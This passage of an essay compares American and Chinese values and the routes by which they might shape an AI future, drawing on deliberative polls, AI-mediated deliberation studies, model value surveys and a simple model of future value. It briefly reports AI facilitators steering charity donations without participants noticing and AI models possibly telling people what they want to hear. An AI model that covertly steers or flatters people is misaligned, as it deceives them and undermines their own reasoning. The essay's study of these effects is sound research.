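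The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 19 of them, either the gap narrowed significantly or both parties ended up on the same side. Averaged over all 26, the gap fell from 3.9 to 3.0 points, so about three quarters of it remained. The parties' feelings about each other also warmed, from about 20 degrees to about 34 on a scale from 0 to 100. The control group barely changed.

Most of the changes in opinion didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, placed participants on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average moved 1.17 points toward the liberal end over the weekend, but ten months later it was only 0.34 points from where it began. Across all topics, the lasting effect seemed to disappear once the researchers accounted for the control group. The weekend did affect how participants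 voted a year later, apparently because it made them more engaged in politics.

The participants may have gone back to their old opinions because they forgot good arguments, not because they found better ones. They went home to a bitter election campaign, and to friends and news sources that often gave them only one side. Even so, opinions that fade within a year are weak evidence of what people would value after long reflection.

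### Why these are weak tests of basic values

Debates over a local budget are mostly about means. People in Zeguo probably wanted clean water before they met, and the discussion helped them see which projects would provide it. National policy debates are often about means too. Democrats who turned against a $15 minimum wage had heard concerns about its effects in different parts of the country, and they could change their minds about the policy while caring just as much about low-paid workers.

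Neither poll asked people to choose between freedom and security in general, or to say what children owe their parents. The organisers of each poll chose the options, so participants could only rank what was on the list. Each poll also brought together citizens of only one country. Americans and Chinese could each become better informed and more public-spirited while remaining just as far apart, particularly if they think of "the public" as only their own compatriots.

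### How AI can mediate a discussion

Deliberative polls are expensive and reach few people. AI could let far more people deliberate, and perhaps do so across languages. The best-known experiment is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system at Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works in five steps:

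1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to pick the best few.
3. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
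4. Each person privately criticises the winning statement.
5. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticism. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes for each question. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, though the mediators were ordinary participants with some training, not professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the originals about two thirds of the time.

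The researchers also checked whether people's own positions became more alike:

group agreement = difference between the share who agree and the share who disagree

Group agreement rose by about 8 points on average after discussion, as it would if 4 in every 100 people switched to the majority's side. Agreement here is the percentage of the group in the majority minus the percentage in the minority, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20, or 60 points. In one set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. After most discussions, though, participants said their views hadn't changed.

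The system doesn't seem to have ignored minorities. On average, 29 percent of a group held the minority position, and the first statements gave that position the same weight. After criticism, its weight rose to 36 percent. In a separate trial with 200 people representative of Britain, opinion on several subjects shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinion on Brexit, which people may tie more closely to their identity, didn't move.

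Later experiments with other systems had mixed results:

- **Preparing people for discussion.** *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans. Those who first thought the subject through with a chatbot had better discussions than those who didn't (*d* = 0.31), and reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them.
- **Asking people for their reasons.** In *Beyond argumentation*, which reports experiments with 5,000 people, a chatbot that prompted people to explain their views moderated extreme positions on a proposal linking gun regulation to mental health.
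- **Sharing information.** Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, reports that an AI facilitator led groups to share more of what they knew. The experiment had 1,475 participants, who had to choose the best city for a sporting event. Their final choices were no better.
- **Reaching consensus.** Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators didn't increase agreement, but participants preferred having them.

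None of these studies compared Chinese and American participants. The closest Chinese project didn't involve deliberation. Researchers interviewed 92 residents of one community and trained a small language model to answer questions about local policies on their behalf. It got the answers right about half the time. A residents' committee could use such a model to revise a parking rule without contacting the residents, who would then have no chance to hear an argument and change their minds.

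### Reasons, persuasion or the model's leanings?

Agreement is good evidence about people's reflective values only if they reached it for good reasons. Participants in Zeguo showed some signs of doing so. The share of factual questions they answered correctly rose from 31 to 42 percent, and those who knew more at the end tended to account for more of the change in ratings. But this link between knowledge and changes in ratings was clear for only three of the six kinds of project whose ratings changed most.

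People can also converge because they want to fit in or because someone argues skilfully. Confidential questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. In the British experiments, people who only read one another's opinions didn't converge, so the mediation made a difference. The system's statements may have made other people's reasons easier to understand. But the system also presented these statements as the group's view, and some people may have moved toward them for that reason.

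The model's own leanings may also have shifted people's views. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups that saw more statements on one side of an issue moved further toward that side, and found no clear link. That makes simple bias less likely, but a model could still influence people through which arguments it includes or how it words them.

The charity experiment shows that a facilitator can steer people without their noticing. The AI facilitators shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points without changing overall agreement. Participants said they liked the facilitators mainly for including everyone, although participation was no more equal than before. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators steered the outcome. So a discussion may have been manipulated even if the participants thought it was fair.

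One way to look for manipulation is to compare different methods. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models, and most discussed proposals from earlier deliberative polls. Their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as those of the poll participants, and the six models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, had very similar effects. This could mean that good arguments persuade people whoever presents them. It could also mean that the models share the leanings of the text they learned from, and that the people who write briefing materials for polls have similar leanings.

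There is some evidence that AI models lean toward American values. Haslett and colleagues found that "U.S. Values Persist in Chinese LLMs". *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) reports that AI agents representing different cultures drifted toward the American position when they simply debated. If real Chinese and American participants used a model with this leaning as their mediator, they might end up agreeing on American values even if neither side had the better argument.

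In a good experiment, researchers would ask Chinese and American participants the same questions about values in their own languages. They would randomly assign participants to AI models with different leanings, vary the order of the arguments and survey everyone again a year later. If participants reached the same views whichever model they used, and kept them, good reasons would be a more likely explanation than persuasion.

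### Would some disagreements survive ideal reflection?

Even perfect deliberation might leave people divided. The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue for this in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008):

1. People who believe in objective moral truths often blame moral disagreement on some defect. One side has the facts wrong, reasons badly or is biased by self-interest.
2. A disagreement that would remain after everybody had corrected such defects is a fundamental one.
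3. Some actual disagreements don't seem to come from any of these defects.
4. So some moral disagreement would probably survive ideal reflection.

Some of their evidence for step 3 compares Chinese and American participants. The psychologist Kaiping Peng, working with Doris and two other philosophers, gave both groups a version of an old puzzle called the magistrate and the mob. An unknown member of an ethnic minority has committed a murder. Unless the authorities punish someone soon, rioters will attack the minority and kill or injure many people. The police chief and the judge knowingly convict and imprison an innocent member of the minority, and the riots never happen.

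Americans were more likely to say the officials had acted wrongly and deserved punishment. Chinese participants were more likely to hold the potential rioters responsible for the innocent man's conviction. Doris and Plakias think this may be a fundamental disagreement over whether officials may sacrifice one person's rights for the good of a community.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the trolley experiments, in which Chinese participants were less willing than Americans to sacrifice one person for five. Those experiments were about individuals rather than officials, and the victim died instead of going to prison.

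Critics can reply that the two groups may have disagreed about the facts. The story states that the conviction prevented the riots, but readers bring their own assumptions to it:

- An American may expect the truth to come out and cause worse riots later, or may think of real cases in which police framed members of minorities.
- A Chinese participant may picture far more deaths, perhaps because of family memories of the Cultural Revolution.
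- Someone who trusts the authorities may assume that they had already tried everything else.

If these assumptions explain the gap, better information could close it. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues more generally that it is very hard to show that people from two cultures are judging the same act, even when they hear the same description.

Doris and Plakias can reply that critics should have to show that the factual explanation is true, not merely possible. Researchers could test it by asking participants how many people they think would die, how likely the truth is to come out and whether the officials had other options. They could then compare Chinese and American participants who gave the same answers. Peng and his colleagues never published their study in full, so it is better treated as an example of what a fundamental disagreement might look like than as proof that one exists.

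Doris and Plakias's other main example comes from within the United States. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found that white Southerners were more likely than Northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. If that disagreement is fundamental, Americans would still disagree after ideal reflection, so there would be no single set of American reflective values to compare with Chinese ones.

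### Extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a version of ideal reflection meant as a goal for a very powerful AI. "Volition" here means what someone would choose if they understood the situation. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is then box B.

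The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act only on the wishes that most of them shared. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to rule out an outcome than to bring one about. The proposal covers all of humanity rather than the citizens of whichever country builds the AI, and it doesn't assume that people would agree about everything. If they remained divided over the magistrate, the AI would leave that question alone.

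People with different starting points could reflect perfectly well and still disagree. Suppose two people each believe that officials must never punish the innocent and that officials should do whatever saves the most lives. Both realize from the magistrate's case that they can't keep both principles. One holds the first more firmly and gives up the second, while the other does the reverse. They now disagree about which principle is right, even though both are consistent and may agree on every fact.

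The conditions in Yudkowsky's proposal can also have opposite effects. For example, the typical American might score 6 on a scale of personal independence and wish to score 8, while the typical Chinese person scores 4 and wishes to score 2 (the numbers are invented). Becoming the people they wish to be would widen the gap from 2 points to 6. If growing up together then moved each of them a third of the way toward the other, the gap would shrink back to 2. Whether reflection brings the two peoples together would depend on how much weight the AI gave each condition and the order in which it applied them.

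The result also depends on how a procedure combines people's preferences. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains that an earlier version of the Habermas Machine could count everyone's preferences equally or consider only the most dissatisfied person. Suppose three people rate one policy 9 out of 10 and a fourth rates it 1, while all four rate another policy 5. Averaging the ratings favours the first policy (7 against 5), but considering only the most dissatisfied person favours the second (5 against 1).

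There is evidence that the views people reach through deliberation can depend on the procedure. Hewitt and colleagues reused questions from deliberative polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on these questions had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, but it didn't narrow when people talked to AI models. The models may have told people what they wanted to hear, while other citizens didn't. The participants and dates also differed, so the procedure may not explain the whole difference.

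The choice of procedure also depends partly on values. Hewitt and colleagues note that deliberative polling comes from Western liberal traditions, and that Confucian traditions may not share its assumptions. A liberal may want each person to weigh the arguments and answer in private. A Confucian may think that people reflect best with help from their family and good teachers, and may distrust any conclusion that a person would be ashamed to defend in front of those people. An AI could run several procedures and act only on conclusions that all of them produced, but this might leave it without guidance on the questions that divide people most.

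## Would citizens' values or rulers' values shape the outcome?

Citizens' values matter to an AI future only if they affect what governments and companies do. Besides voting, citizens can have influence by protesting, by holding the same values as the officials and developers who make the decisions, and by writing the text that models learn from. Chinese citizens can't vote their national leaders out, so any influence they have depends on these other routes.

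### Does American policy follow public opinion?

The most famous study of this question, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), suggests that ordinary Americans have little influence on federal policy. Gilens and Page took 1,779 poll questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. They estimated support among middle-income Americans and those at the 90th income percentile, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

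By itself, middle-income support predicted which proposals succeeded, but the link almost disappeared once the model included the positions of affluent Americans and interest groups. With those held constant, a proposal had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether a small minority or a large majority of middle-income Americans favoured it. The chance rose from about 18 percent when one in five affluent Americans favoured a proposal to about 45 percent when four in five did. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, though they often get what they want because the affluent want it too.

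That is a claim about causes, as *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) points out, and it is hard to separate the influence of two groups that usually agree. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien) found that majorities of the affluent and the middle took the same side on 90 percent of the proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, a gap that chance could explain. The affluent did somewhat better at getting changes made. The government adopted 37 percent of the proposals only they favoured and 26 percent of those only the middle favoured.

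*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) found a flaw in Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at proposals on which income groups differed by more than 10 points. The table illustrates the problem with invented numbers.

| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 35% |
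| The rich | 50% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 35% |

Among proposals that the rich like more, an extra 20 points of support from the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. The same is true among proposals that the poor like more. But if we combine all four rows, the average chance is 35 percent at every level of support from the poor, so the poor seem to have no influence (an effect called Simpson's paradox).

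Gilens and Page used all the proposals, which avoids this problem, but Enns argues that their results depend heavily on an uncertain correction for measurement error. Before that correction, middle-income and affluent Americans' support for the proposals had a correlation of 0.94, so Enns thinks the data can't show which income group policy follows. When Enns treated the public as a single group, policy responded to it about as much as to business groups.

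These data also don't cover the super-rich, as the statistician Andrew Gelman and Enns agree in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026). A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in California might earn together. The people who own and run AI companies are far richer.

Public opinion probably has some influence on ordinary American policy, but nobody knows how often citizens get the policies they want only because richer people want them too. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, argues that such agreement is no substitute for influence. The difference could become important if AI raised share prices and cut wages. The rich and middle-income people might then want very different policies, and citizens who had relied on agreement with the rich would get their way less often.

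The most important decisions about AI may also be unlike anything in these data. Pollsters ask about proposals that people are already debating, and governments usually have years to act on them. A decision to give AI control of weapons, or to build a system that nobody can later switch off, might be made quickly and in secret. Americans had no say in building the atomic bomb because almost none of them knew about it, and even Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

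### How do Chinese officials respond to citizens?

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a request on the official websites of 2,103 Chinese counties, posing as an unemployed man who wanted help getting income support for his family. Three randomly assigned versions of the request included an extra sentence meant to put pressure on the officials or win their favour.

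| What the writer added | Counties that replied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| A hint that people in the same situation might act together | 42% |
| A threat to tell higher officials | 40% |
| A claim to be a loyal, long-standing Party member | 36% |

The effect of Party loyalty was small enough to be due to chance. The other two results suggest that local officials act out of fear of protest and of their superiors.

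Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, sent 1,225 letters to Chinese city governments asking about matters such as welfare benefits and business taxes, and received helpful answers to 43 percent. In similar American studies, state legislators answered between 19 and 57 percent of letters, depending on the question. The comparison is rough because Chinese cities have large bureaucracies and American state legislators have small staffs.

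Also, officials can answer letters without being under citizens' control. *Direct Election, Bureaucratic Appointment and Local Government Responsiveness in Taiwan* reports that elected local officials replied less often than appointed ones, and wrote shorter and worse answers.

Both Chinese experiments tested requests for information that officials could easily give. Explaining how to apply for benefits doesn't change who qualifies for them. The leadership can ignore the public when deciding who holds power. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2, although the list experiment described earlier put public support at about 37 percent.

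Protest has occasionally affected national policy. In late 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against strict pandemic controls, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. But the controls were also damaging the economy and failing to stop the virus, so the protests may only have hastened the change.

### Do officials and developers share the public's values?

Leaders whom nobody can remove might still act on the public's values if they share them. There is little direct evidence about this. Gilens and Page report that on 13 policy questions in 2011, the views of the richest 2 percent of Americans correlated at 0.91 with those of the richest tenth, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. They also note that affluent Americans tend to want less government spending.

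People in technology differ from other rich Americans. A survey published in 2019 by David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra found that technology entrepreneurs tended to favour redistribution, liberal social policies and openness to the rest of the world, but to oppose regulation. If AI developers are similar, they may be more generous to foreigners than the American public, but less willing to accept the rules that many Americans want for AI.

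Surveys of Chinese officials have mostly asked how they do their jobs. *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation* asked 1,377 provincial and city leaders, through a list experiment, about using citizens' preferences in policy. Manion's *Authoritarian Parochialism* surveyed 5,130 delegates to local congresses about representation. Neither was designed to compare officials' basic values with the public's, and the handful of people at the top don't answer surveys. The indirect evidence is that Party members are more conservative about sex than other Chinese people, and that elites are more hawkish.

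Developers' own values probably matter less in China than in the United States. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang writes that Chinese AI executives leave it to the state to decide what AI is for and whose values it serves. Seeming too independent can be risky, as they saw when Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view for five years after criticizing financial regulators. American executives, by contrast, publish their own plans for the economy and for relations with China.

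### What if rulers no longer need their citizens?

Rulers have selfish as well as moral reasons to heed citizens. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025, in a paper called *Gradual Disempowerment*, that AI could remove many of the selfish ones. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Rulers depend on citizens to do the work, pay the taxes and serve as soldiers and police.
2. Citizens can therefore hurt a government by striking, refusing to pay or disobeying orders.
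3. AI and robots could eventually do most of this work and produce most of the wealth that governments tax.
4. Ignoring citizens would then cost rulers much less, so they would have less reason to heed them.

Oil offers a partial test, because a government funded by oil has less need to tax its people. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth was linked to less democracy. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and remained one. However, even oil states still need workers and soldiers, so AI could weaken citizens' position much more than oil does.

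In China, AI could weaken the two threats that worked in the county experiment, which were to protest and to complain to officials' superiors. Wang points out that to protest, people must find one another, communicate and act together, and AI surveillance exposes them at each step. Officials would have less protest to fear. Threats to tell their superiors would also matter less if those superiors could monitor local officials directly. Distelhorst and Hou argue that cities answer letters partly because the state needs to learn about citizens' problems and because people stop writing if nobody replies. A government that could learn the same things from surveillance would have less reason to answer.

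Replacing soldiers with machines would also remove people who can refuse orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. His refusal didn't stop the crackdown because other commanders obeyed, but rulers whose army was mostly machines would need far fewer people to obey them.

American elections don't formally depend on citizens' usefulness, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. But a president who ignored an election would need officials, soldiers and workers to cooperate, and AI could reduce that need too. The federal government also gets most of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. If most income went to a few AI companies, the government might come to depend on those companies instead of workers.

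Courts, state governments and competing companies could all slow this down in the United States. Judges can block illegal orders. States have their own elections, laws and police, so a leader would have to overcome many separate governments. Several companies compete at the frontier of AI, and none can impose its values on everyone while customers can switch to another. But officials can defy judges, presidents can take command of the states' National Guard troops, and one company could pull far ahead of the rest.

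China's courts and provinces offer less protection, since the Party controls both. Wang reports a recent Chinese court ruling that a company could not fire an employee because AI had taken over the job, but the ruling doesn't show that a court would protect citizens from the Party.

A stronger counterargument for China is that the Party bases its claim to rule on serving the people. If its leaders believe in that duty, or want to be remembered well, they may keep raising living standards after they no longer need workers. Rich countries already support many people who will never be able to work or fight. But leaders who cared about citizens' welfare could still ignore citizens' views on everything else.

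The argument applies to rulers in both countries, but Americans start with more ways to resist. How long they kept those would depend partly on whether they used them while the government still needed workers and soldiers.

### Whose values do AI models express?

Citizens' values could also reach the future through the AI models themselves, though developers and governments try to set the models' values deliberately. Chinese rules require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values", which are the Party's choice and not necessarily the public's. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes American efforts as looser, consisting largely of principles that companies write for themselves. Drexel also doubts that a technology automatically carries the values of the society that built it.

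In December 2025, Haslett and colleagues tested this with ten Chinese models, from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and ten American ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models answered the 36 questions of the MFQ-2, the revised moral foundations questionnaire, and the 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts can be justified. Each model answered in English or Chinese, and was told that it was American, that it was Chinese, or neither. It answered 20 times under each of these six conditions.

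The researchers then compared each model's average answers with those of individual Americans and Chinese. After the adjustment to the ratings described earlier, their similarity measure is equivalent to a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of answers follow the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated.

On both surveys, the Chinese and American models all answered more like Americans. Their answers correlated more strongly with those of individual Americans than with those of individual Chinese participants, by about 0.18 on the MFQ-2 and 0.3 on the World Values Survey. The gap for models made in China was only about 0.03 smaller on the World Values Survey, and no different on the MFQ-2. Using a participant's own language, or telling the model that it shared their nationality, raised the correlation by about 0.04 at most. Five models refused to answer some World Values Survey questions,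 such as the one on abortion, so the main comparison on that survey left them out.

On the MFQ-2, care accounted for about a third of the gap, because the models and Americans both rated it highly. On the World Values Survey, the questions that contributed most were about homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming benefits without being entitled to them. Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American models.

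Even the average Chinese answers on the MFQ-2 were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers, perhaps because the Chinese participants' answers varied more or were more careless. Either would make any fixed set of answers, including a model's, match them less well, so the questionnaire may be a poor test of whether a model has "Chinese" values. But every model leaned toward Americans much more than the average Chinese answers did, so variation or carelessness is less likely to explain the whole result. The World Values Survey evidence is firmer because the average Chinese answers there were closer to individual Chinese participants' answers, as one would expect.

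Companies keep their training data secret, so the causes are uncertain. About half of the text on the internet is in English. Some Chinese developers may have trained models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Developers also train models to be harmless, which could raise the models' ratings of care regardless of country.

A newer experiment gives reason not to treat such answers as a model's settled values. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to three American models and Alibaba's Qwen3. The prompts named a country as the user's home, the model's own home, or the home of someone whose answer the model should predict. The answers often changed substantially with the wording. For three of the four models, the answers came closest to those of real people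 from that country when the prompt asked for a prediction. A model can therefore predict what Chinese people tend to think without giving those answers as its own.

Questionnaires also reveal little about what a model will do. Chinese models may answer questions about divorce as Americans do, but tests have found that they systematically limit their answers about Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xi Jinping. A model that gives compassion the highest rating might still help a government track down dissidents if its developer had trained it to obey. To find out, researchers would have to give models realistic tasks, such as compiling a list of protest organizers for the police, and see which models refused.

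## How much would a difference in citizens' values change the value of the long-run future?

Researchers who calculate cultural distance give every survey question the same weight. A disagreement over petitions counts as much as one over how to treat strangers, even though the disagreement over petitions may hardly affect the far future. We therefore can't use the distance of 0.15 between the United States and China to work out how much better one country's future would be than the other's.

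Suppose two countries give identical answers to 98 of 100 questions and opposite answers to the other two, which ask whether anyone deserves endless punishment and whether digital minds have rights. Digital minds are computer programs with experiences or interests of their own, and some future AI systems might be digital minds. The cultural distance between these countries is 0.02, less than the 0.026 between the United States and Canada. But if most minds in the future are digital, those two answers could matter more than the other 98 combined. Two countries could also disagree about God, divorce and whom they want as neighbours, and still build futures of about equal worth.

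### Values that could matter for the long run

Concern for strangers could matter a great deal, since nearly everyone in the long-run future will be a stranger to the people who shape it. The surveys' statements about compassion don't mention foreigners or people who haven't been born.

Animals and digital minds could matter even more because there may be so many of them. In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) suggests that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Digital minds could one day far outnumber people, and MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote some of the essays, think a society could go wrong by giving them too few rights or too many. Digital minds that people own like ordinary software may have much worse lives than they could have had. But if digital minds can vote,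 they may soon outvote humanity, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values are especially important.

Attitudes to punishment matter because future technology might let someone inflict suffering for as long as they liked. Openness to moral change matters because today's majority could be wrong about any of these subjects. There is little direct evidence on how American and Chinese views of animals or digital minds compare, and many people have no opinion about digital minds.

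Where the two publics agree, the agreement may not last. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that people with different ideals all want health and wealth today because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they may want very different things. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might aim for lives of unbroken bliss, which someone who values friendship and achievement would consider nearly empty. David Althaus, who studies the long-term risks of fanaticism, similarly expects abundance to settle many disputes about means, such as how to create jobs, and leave people arguing about their ultimate values.

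### A simple model

We can measure the value of a future on a scale from 0, for human extinction with no worthy successor, to 1, for about the best future that humanity could reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse define the numbers on this scale using gambles, so a future is worth 0.6 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. People with different moral standards will give the same future different numbers.

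For each country,

worth of its future = *c*·*u* + (1 − *c*)·*r*

Here *c* is how much say citizens have, from 0 to 1, *u* is the worth of a future built on citizens' values, and *r* is the worth of one built on rulers' values. "Rulers" can include the heads of AI companies. With A for America, C for China and a bar for the average of the two countries, the gap between their futures is

*c̄*(*u*A − *u*C) + (1 − *c̄*)(*r*A − *r*C) + (*c*A − *c*C)(*ū* − *r̄*)

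The three parts come from differences in citizens' values, in rulers' values, and in how much say citizens have. The third part also depends on whether citizens have better values than rulers, because giving citizens more say improves the future only if they do.

Suppose citizens' values have a weight of 0.5 in shaping America's future and 0.2 in shaping China's, with rulers' values making up the rest. Suppose also that a future built on American citizens' values is worth 0.62, one built on Chinese citizens' values is worth 0.60, and one built on either country's rulers' values is worth 0.40. These numbers are invented. America's future is then worth 0.51 and China's 0.44, a gap of 0.070. The difference in citizens' values accounts for only 0.007 of this gap (the average weight of 0.35 × the 0.02 difference in value), and Americans' greater say accounts for the other 0.063. The table shows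 how these results change with different numbers.

| Change | America's advantage | Part due to citizens' values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 0.007 |
| American citizens' say falls to 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Chinese citizens have the better values (0.62 against 0.60) | 0.056 | −0.007 |
| Both of the changes above | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Rulers have better values than citizens (0.70 in both countries) | −0.020 | 0.007 |

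If Americans lost their greater say, most of the advantage would disappear. If they kept it, America's future would be better even if Chinese citizens had slightly better values. The two futures would be equally good only if Chinese citizens' values were better by 0.18, for example 0.70 against 0.52.

America's advantage in these examples depends heavily on the assumption that citizens have better values than rulers. This assumption could be false on some subjects, such as how to treat foreigners, if AI developers resemble other technology entrepreneurs. Nobody knows the real value of *c* for decisions about AI, and AI could reduce citizens' say in both countries.

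### What a weighted average leaves out

The formula is exact if *c* is the chance that citizens' values decide everything. But citizens may decide some matters and rulers others, in which case the value of the whole future may not be an average of the values of its parts.

Suppose a future's worth is the product of five factors, such as how well it treats people, animals and digital minds, each scored from 0 to 1. If one country's future scores 0.9 on all five, and the other's scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth, the futures are worth 0.59 and 0.07. Averaging the factors instead would give 0.90 and 0.74. So when the factors multiply, a single difference in values can matter a great deal, even if the two publics agree about everything else. A single bad decision by rulers could also waste most of what citizens' good values achieve.

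The formula also assumes that rulers' values don't depend on how much say citizens have, but rulers who can lose an election have a reason to behave better. If American citizens' say fell to 0.2 and this also lowered the worth of a future shaped by American rulers from 0.40 to 0.30, China's future would be better than America's by 0.076, even though American citizens would still have the better values.

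A weighted average always lies between *u* and *r*, but the actual result could fall outside that range. It could be better than both if citizens and rulers cooperated, since each might get most of what they wanted, or worse than both if they fought.

### Are good futures a narrow target?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best one humanity could reach. They argue that few likely futures would qualify:

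1. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong.
2. Wealth and freedom wouldn't prevent every such mistake. A hundred billion happy people who could do almost anything they liked might still misunderstand what makes a life good, or leave nearly all of the galaxies unused.
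3. One serious mistake can cost most of the future's value, as it does when we multiply factors.
4. So only a narrow range of futures are mostly great, and people probably won't reach one unless they deliberately try to.

They illustrate step 3 by multiplying five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

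Someone could reject step 3 by arguing that value levels off once enough people are living well, so a hundred billion happy people might already achieve most of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that it is surprisingly hard to work out a plausible view on which great futures are easy to reach. But their conclusion also implies that a 60 percent chance of the best future, with a 40 percent chance of extinction, would be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has some reason to doubt that great futures are so hard to reach.

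If they are right, 0.62 and 0.60 are far too high for futures built on citizens' present values. According to Forethought, MacAskill expects the future to be worth only 5 to 10 percent of the best one if humanity survives. Futures built on the two publics' values might then be worth 0.06 and 0.05, for example. Even that gap of 0.01 could be as valuable as a substantial reduction in the risk of extinction. MacAskill calculates that if humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and the future is worth 0.1 if it does, raising that value to 0.125 is as good as eliminating the risk of extinction.

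That makes even small differences in values worth studying, but it doesn't show which country's values are better. Neither public has worked out how to treat digital minds or what to do with distant galaxies. If both publics' current values are mistaken, it may matter more which country would let people keep looking for better ones.

The stakes also depend on how the worth of likely futures varies. If nearly all of them were either extremely good or close to worthless, citizens' values would matter only by changing the odds of an extremely good one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people can also improve the long-run future in ways other than reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. If so, a country's values could still matter after humanity had avoided extinction and permanent tyranny.

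### How trade changes the stakes

A country might reach a mostly great future even if few of its people valued the right things, because those few could trade with everyone else. Forethought gives the example of a group that wants a comfortable utopia and a smaller group that wants as much happiness as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. The weighted average would instead give each group's aims influence only in proportion to the group's power.

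People with different values can also benefit from the same resources. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares only about wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If they split their resources equally and worked separately, each might get half of what they wanted. If they worked together, each might get, say, 90 percent.

Trade is hardest when people want to use the same things in incompatible ways. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both value worship but believe in different gods, and Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob have more similar values, but each would gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other. Cultural distance could therefore be a poor guide to how well Americans and Chinese could cooperate. Two publics with very similar values could still fight over an island, while a public that cared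 most about liberty and one that cared most about material security might find a settlement that gave both nearly everything they wanted.

If trade worked well, the values of the average citizen would matter less than whether minorities had any resources to trade with. Forethought considers minorities as small as one person in a million. That would be about 1,400 people in China and 340 in the United States, so both countries could easily contain people with unusually good values. But these people would achieve little if a few leaders controlled everything.

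American democracy wouldn't necessarily protect these minorities either. A majority could ban something it cared little about but a minority valued greatly, such as creating new kinds of digital minds. Countries therefore need limits on majorities as well as on rulers to get the full benefit of trade.

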